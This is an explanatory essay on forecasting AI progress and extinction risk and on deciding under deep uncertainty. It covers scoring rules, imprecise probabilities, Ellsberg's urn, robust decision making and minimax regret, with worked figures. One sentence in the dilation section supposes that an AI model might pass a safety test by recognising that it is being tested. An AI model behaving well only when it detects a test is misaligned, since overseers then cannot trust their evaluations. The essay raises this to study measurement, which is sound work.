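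These figures depend heavily on the set-up. If both people forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out. The better forecaster then leads by an average of about 0.000025 per event on the logarithmic score, with a standard deviation of about 0.005, and the number needed falls to roughly:

(1.645 × 0.005 ÷ 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

Only 1% of those events have true probabilities below 1%, so about a thousand events would be enough if all of them were of that kind. Large exaggerations are even easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million. Probably none will happen, but if her 1% estimates were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that.

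A few hundred similar questions could therefore expose the habit. But there aren't that many questions similar to human extinction by AI, and this lack supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument more than the thought experiment does. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal makes a related point. A trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, not the kind people worry about.

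They also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. In addition, under the logarithmic score, the penalty for an estimate of zero is unlimited if the event happens, so someone deciding between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to choose a number closer to 1%.

#### The replies

Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, answered them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words, and that readers interpret words like "unlikely" very differently. Numbers also show how opinion changes. Two months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2022 at 34%. By two weeks before the invasion, they had raised it to 70%. At about that time, Al Jazeera ran an article saying Russia would not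 invade.

This is a good case for probabilities in general, but the invasion question resolved within months. Numbers can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

One of Hickman's own examples shows a benefit she doesn't mention. She imagines a sceptic who gives an AI catastrophe a chance of about one in a million. He would raise this to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which he thinks has a 1% chance. But these numbers don't multiply out:

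0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

The cyberattack route alone gives a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, ten times the forecaster's total of one in a million. He has to either raise that total or lower the chance of catastrophe he would give after an attack. If he had said only that catastrophe was "very unlikely" and that an attack would make him "more concerned", nobody could have spotted the contradiction.

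Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, objected that uncertainty about the risk doesn't favor a low estimate over a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about probability. They answer in a footnote that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a principle about government, and it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

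Another commenter, Malcolm Sharpe, asked what forecasters assume people will do when they estimate the probability of doom. We can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. A legislator needs two forecasts, one with a new law and one without it, but we can only ever check one of them against what happens. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI forecasters on this kind of question with Freeciv, a strategy game they can replay from the same position with one thing changed.

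Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare figure such as 10% is a poor justification for a costly law, and the replies don't make it a better one. But their argument doesn't show that the risk is small, or that officials would judge it better without numbers. It also doesn't rule out forecasts like that of the task horizon. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones, because people can build up a record on them, as long as nobody reads too much into a milestone. For example, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040, but the question defined matching human intelligence by exam results.

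### What we can score soon

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved clearly, according to Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). Anyone who wants to learn from mistakes before 2030 therefore needs questions that resolve in a year or two and for which rival views imply different answers.

The 80% task horizon at the end of 2026 is a good number to check forecasts against. The expert panel's median was 3.4 hours, and Todd predicted 6. The AI Futures Project calculates that at the pace of *AI 2027* it would be about three working weeks, or 120 hours. If METR has enough long tasks to measure the horizon, the result will count heavily against at least one of these figures. It will be much weaker evidence about whether AI can replace workers. Eli Lifland's and Ege Erdil's forecasts of when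 AGI will arrive have differed by decades, mainly because they disagree about how much benchmark scores mean.

The four classes for 2030 can't be scored for another four years, but a forecaster can test the inputs now, especially the doubling time. For questions that may never resolve, researchers have tried *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. It worked about as well as ordinary scoring for forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it may produce groupthink where evidence is scarce, since the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to copy the last published median.

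### What to publish with a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and nobody who replied to them disagrees. A reader should be able to find the exact question, the reasons, the inputs and what would change the numbers. For the worked forecast, this takes four short paragraphs:

> On 31 December 2030, the 50% task horizon of the best AI system on software tasks will be under one working month (15%), one month to one year (34%), one to ten years (22%) or longer (29%). METR or a similar independent group will decide the outcome, and the forecast is void if none can make an estimate. The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. The range is wide because nobody knows whether AI will speed up its own development enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. The inputs are a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, a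 median doubling time of 7 months with a spread of 0.6, and a 15% chance that progress stops in July 2028. The spread and the chance of a stop are judgements. The doubling time matters most. If it were 5 months, the chance of a horizon beyond ten years would rise from 29% to 49%. A measured horizon above 50 hours in February 2027 would raise the chance from 29% to 56%, and a lower measurement would reduce it to 10%.

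## Deciding when no single set of probabilities is trusted

An official might not trust the worked forecast's 29% chance of a task horizon beyond ten working years, because changing two inputs at once can change it substantially. It falls to 12% with a spread of 0.3 and a 38% chance that progress stops. It rises to 64% with a median doubling time of 5 months and a starting horizon of 60.6 hours. An official who can't choose among these figures still has to decide whether to prepare for fast progress.

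### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people know the odds, from *uncertainty*, where they don't. Grossi adds that the odds may be unknown either because nobody has access to them or because they don't exist. He finds the distinction philosophically dubious, since uncertainty is also a kind of risk, but it has become standard in economics.

John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction. He wrote in 1937 that on some matters "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". His examples, repeated in Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, include the price of copper in twenty years' time and the date at which a new invention will be obsolete.

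Keynes also distinguished what evidence suggests from how much of it there is, which he called its *weight*. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and another has an unknown bias and no record. Many people would give each a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but they have far more evidence for the first estimate. One more head would barely change it, but would raise the estimate for the untested coin to 67% under Laplace's rule. Defenders of single probabilities say this captures the difference well enough, but it doesn't explain why someone would rather bet on the tested coin.

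### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg turned that preference into a puzzle. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays the same prize:

| The bet wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

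Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they want the best chance of winning, the first preference means they think red is more likely than blue. The second means they think blue is more likely than red, because yellow is in both bets. No single set of probabilities fits both choices.

A person who judges each bet by its lowest possible chance makes these choices, since 1/3 is higher than 0 and 2/3 is higher than 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives another explanation, which is that some participants may suspect the experimenter has rigged the mixture, because people who offer bets in ordinary life often know something the other side doesn't. Some experiments have found the pattern less common than economists usually assume.

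### Refusing to weight is not weighting equally

Someone who applies the principle of indifference to the 60 marbles of unknown color gives blue a 1/3 chance, the same as red, so she doesn't mind which she bets on. If the prize for blue rises by a dollar, she should prefer blue. Someone who refuses to give blue a probability may still prefer red, or still be undecided, after the extra dollar.

The same test works for AI. A planner who gives each of the OECD's four classes 25% should be willing to buy or sell a $25 ticket that pays $100 if progress accelerates. A planner who thinks nobody can assign probabilities to the classes may refuse to do either. When Aaronson appealed to Knightian uncertainty about superintelligent AI, he was refusing to give odds, not claiming that the odds were even.

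*Imprecise probability* formalizes this attitude by representing a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions instead of just one. The set contains every distribution that her evidence doesn't rule out. An event's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability it has under any distribution in the set. For the urn, the probability of red is 1/3 under every distribution, while the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3.

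Blue and yellow each have a probability range from 0 to 2/3, but no distribution in the set assigns 2/3 to both, because the two must add up to 2/3. The ranges alone omit this constraint, so the theory works with whole distributions.

Using a set of distributions also avoids one problem with equal shares, which gave different answers depending on whether the scale was months per doubling or doublings per year. The set of *all* distributions over a range of doubling times is the same on either scale. But within that set, the probability of a doubling time under 6 months can be anything from 0 to 100%, which doesn't help a planner. A useful set has to leave out some distributions, and the forecaster has to justify leaving them out.

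### Three objections to ranges

#### A missed profit

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. He imagines two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

A person with a single probability for rain takes at least one of the two bets, because Bet A is worth taking below 60% and Bet B above 40%. If her range runs from 10% to 80%, however, some members of her committee like Bet A and others don't, so it seems reasonable either to take it or to refuse. The same is true of Bet B. She may therefore refuse A and then B a minute later, giving up a guaranteed $5 even though she knew both bets were coming.

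Elga considers several repairs. The bettor could use the middle of her range, 45%, but then she would pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and there would be little point in having a range. Refusing Bet A could narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she accepts Bet B, but that is like becoming more confident of rain because you put on a raincoat. She could also refuse A while planning to accept B, but Elga questions why the plan should bind her, since B's payoffs are the same whether or not she was offered A.

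Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler shows that at least one version of the theory of imprecise probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets.

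Someone who considers the two bets together can easily accept them, because the pair gains $5 under every distribution in her set. A government is more likely to miss such a gain if one department decides whether to prepare for fast AI progress and another decides whether to prepare for a slump. Each could reasonably reject its own proposal even if the two together were worth adopting.

#### Indecision

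When the range of probabilities is wide, the committee often disagrees about which option is best. The philosopher Jon Williamson sees the resulting paralysis as a fault in the theory. Its defenders answer that when the evidence favours neither option, an honest account of someone's beliefs shouldn't favour one.

That is a fair answer about what to believe, but an official who has to sign a budget also needs a rule for choosing. One rule permits any option that is best according to at least one member of the committee. A more cautious rule selects the option whose lowest expected value across the members is highest. The two rules can lead to different choices, and evidence about AI can't settle which to adopt.

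#### Learning that makes things worse

New evidence normally narrows a range of probabilities, but it can also widen one, an effect philosophers call *dilation*. Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a statement, X, that an onlooker has no basis for judging. White, who knows whether X is true, paints over the coin's faces and writes "X" on one and "not X" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

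If X is true, the coin has landed heads, and if X is false, it has landed tails. The onlooker's probability for heads must now equal her probability for X, so it has gone from exactly 50% before the toss to a range of 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if "not X" had landed face up, so she knew in advance that looking would leave her less certain.

Defenders reply that every member of the committee has reasoned correctly. A member who gives X 90% now gives heads 90%, and one who gives X 10% now gives heads 10%. They agreed before the toss only because their views about X didn't yet affect the probability they gave heads. This makes dilation easier to accept, but it remains awkward for anyone who pays for research. For example, a safety test could widen the range of probabilities for the risk from an AI system if nobody could tell whether good behaviour in the test came from good training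 or from an ability to recognise tests.

The opposite problem is *inertia*. Someone who starts with a range from 0 to 100% can never narrow it by Bayes' rule, because the rule leaves probabilities of 0 and 100% unchanged. Starting with a slightly narrower range solves this. Suppose the range is 5% to 95%, and evidence arrives that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The range becomes 34% to 99%, and after a second, independent piece of equally strong evidence, the lower end rises to 84%.

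Grossi thinks we can't assign even a range of probabilities to a catch-all class for unknown ways of surviving powerful AI, so we can state the risk of disaster only by assuming a probability for that class. This objection matters less for the task horizon because its four classes need no catch-all.

### Testing plans instead of predicting

In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, challenged colleagues to predict the war using the computer models of combat they had built. The modellers declined because they had built the models for "insight", not prediction. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the models' predictions.

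RAND researchers later found a use for such models in *robust decision making*, in which they run a model thousands of times with different assumptions to find out where a plan fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that the method is meant for cases where the future is too hard to predict to base a sound plan on a single best estimate.

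The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used it in their 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people. Nobody knew how far climate change would reduce the river's flow. The work followed five steps:

1. *Frame the decision.* The participants list their goals, the actions open to them, the uncertainties and a model that connects these. One goal on the Colorado was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.
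2. *Run the plan through many futures.* The team combined records of past flows, reconstructions of ancient climates and climate projections with six levels of demand and two ways of operating the system. This made 23,508 futures, each running to 2060.
3. *Find what the failures have in common.* A program searches the results for the conditions that best separate failure from success. Existing management put the lower basin at risk when the river's average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million.
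4. *Compare the trade-offs.* The two plans that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year in futures with declining supply. A plan with more environmental measures cost $4.75 to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.
5. *Improve the plans and test them again.* The team had the model add new measures, such as water recycling, only when lake levels or recent flows dropped below set limits.

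The states then developed the measures they were least likely to regret. In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom found that taking every measure at once wasted money if the future turned out wet, and that carrying on as before failed if it turned out dry. Plans that added measures only when warning signs appeared did tolerably well in both cases.

Bloom also found that even these plans would probably be inadequate once the chance of a severe decline in supply reached about 30%. It is much easier for a planner to judge whether the chance is above 30% than to estimate it exactly. Two experts who put it at 40% and 70% can agree on what to do, because both estimates are above the threshold.

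The method still depends on judgements about likelihood. A plan that succeeds in 80% of the runs doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of success, because the analysts chose how many dry futures to include. Some analysts pick the plan that does well in the most futures, which treats every future as equally likely. They can guard against this by repeating the comparison, weighting the futures in several different ways.

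#### Applying it to AI

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes using robust decision making for AI policy, testing each strategy across hundreds of futures. But the Colorado team had a long-established model of real dams and reservoirs, and nobody has a comparable model of how AI will affect companies, governments and crime. Running many simulations might therefore only show what follows from one team's assumptions.

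A simpler approach is to *stress-test* a policy by asking how it would perform in a handful of scenarios, usually in a workshop. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) adapts this to written university rules. Each rule is tested on the same activity as AI's role grows from assisting a person to doing delegated work to replacing the person. For example, a rule might require a lecturer to check every mark an AI suggests. This works while the AI suggests a few marks, but becomes a formality once it marks a thousand essays overnight.

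RAND also tests how people respond to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Girven, describing 52 sessions based on nine AI crises, says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. Such exercises can show that no agency has the authority to act in a given emergency, but not whether fixing that gap deserves more money than preparing for a different emergency, because that depends partly on how likely each one is.

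### A worked decision

Suppose a government can spend £10 billion to prepare for fast progress, defined here as a task horizon beyond ten working years at the end of 2030. If progress is fast and the government hasn't prepared, the damage costs £60 billion. Suppose also, for simplicity, that preparation prevents all of that damage.

If *p* is the probability of fast progress, the expected cost of not preparing is £60 billion × *p*. Preparing is cheaper when:

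60 × *p* > 10, so *p* > 1/6, or about 17%

Officials whose range runs from 20% to 50% don't need to agree on a single probability. Without preparation, the expected cost is between £12 billion and £30 billion, so every distribution in their set favours preparing. With a range from 5% to 40%, the expected cost is between £3 billion and £24 billion, and some distributions favour preparing while others don't. The same is true of the 12% to 64% range from the worked forecast. In these two cases, more research is worth paying for only if it might put the whole range on one side of 17%.

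#### Minimax regret

One rule needs no probabilities at all. The *regret* of a choice is how much more it costs than the best choice for the future that actually occurs. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest:

| Choice | Cost if progress is fast | Cost if it isn't | Regret if fast | Regret if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | £10 billion | £10 billion | 0 | £10 billion |
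| Don't prepare | £60 billion | 0 | £50 billion | 0 |

The largest regret is £10 billion for preparing and £50 billion for not preparing, so the government prepares, whichever range of probabilities its officials hold. It would prepare even if everyone agreed that fast progress had a one-in-a-thousand chance, spending £10 billion to avoid an expected loss of £60 million.

Because the rule ignores probability, a far-fetched story can reverse the choice. Suppose progress is slow, but saboteurs take over the government's new emergency computing centre and use it to do £70 billion of damage. Preparing now then has a possible regret of £80 billion, against £50 billion for not preparing, so the rule favours not preparing. If the story has a one-in-a-million chance, it adds only £70,000 to the expected cost of preparing. Someone who wants to prepare could reverse the choice again with an equally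 unlikely story in which being unprepared costs £500 billion.

Officials could leave both stories off the list, but they would be doing so because they judged them too unlikely to plan for. That would be a crude way of using probabilities, because they would give some futures no weight and base their decision on the rest.

#### Using the range as well

A better method is to apply regret to the distributions in the set. Suppose the government could also prepare partially, for £4 billion, which would cut the damage from fast progress to £20 billion. For the range from 5% to 40%, the expected costs in billions of pounds are:

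| Choice | If the chance is 5% | If the chance is 40% | Most it can exceed the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't prepare | 3 | 24 | 14 |
| Prepare partially | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Prepare fully | 10 | 10 | 7 |

At every probability in the range, the expected cost of partial preparation is at most £2 billion higher than that of the best choice. The one-in-a-million future with the saboteurs can't change this, because it is so unlikely that it hardly affects any expected cost. The method still depends on where the range starts and ends, so officials should check whether a slightly different range would change their choice.

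They might also wait for a warning sign, as the Colorado planners did. The February 2027 measurement in the worked forecast has a 42% chance of raising the probability of fast progress to 56%. Otherwise the probability falls to 10%, at which point preparing fully would no longer be worthwhile. If the choice is between preparing fully now and deciding after the measurement, the expected cost of waiting is:

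0.42 × £10 billion + 0.58 × (0.10 × £60 billion) = £7.7 billion

This is less than the £10 billion cost of acting now. Waiting stops being worthwhile if the delay raises the cost of preparation above about £15.5 billion, for example because skilled staff have become scarce.

### Hedging across early and late dates

In his essay for Forethought, Ord does use a probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive, but it is so broad that he faces much the same problem. He warns that ministers who hear the date is very uncertain may make two mistakes. They may pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. They may also put off acting until the experts agree. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before the events, when only blunt and hurried measures will be left.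 Waiting for one measurement on a known date avoids the second mistake, provided there is still time to act on the result.

Ord proposes instead to spread effort across early and late arrival, with somewhat more for early arrival than its probability alone would suggest, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that people who already work full-time on AI risk may focus on it too much, betting on early arrival rather than just insuring against it.

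*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the US government to make avoiding a strategic disaster its first priority, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible.

#### Why slow projects keep their value

Many useful projects take years to pay off, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Ord's example is a book, which needs about five years from planning to influence. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. If a book that comes too late is worth nothing, it keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline:

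(1 − 0.20) × 100% = 80%

A five-year project therefore has to be only 1.25 times as valuable as a quick one to be the better choice. People's best option is often several times better than their next best, so Ord guesses that a project taking five to ten years would still be the best choice about half the time. Some projects also grow over time. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined.

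The 80% depends on Ord's own dates. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI will match top experts by the end of 2030. If work has to be finished before AI reaches that level, a five-year project begun at the start of 2026 keeps only about half its value, so it has to be about twice as good as a quick one. Ord also points out that few people work on AI safety now compared with the number he expects later, so direct work done today may count for more. This difference can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

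Plans for AI arriving late also have to allow for other changes in the world. By 2035 the United States will have a different president, other companies may lead in AI, and China may have overtaken the West in making chips. Ord therefore advises against tailoring long projects to the people now in power, and against making predictions that would discredit the forecaster if AI came late. No one person has to prepare for every date. Someone with contacts in today's government can work on next year's emergency plans while someone else trains students who will be most useful in 2035.
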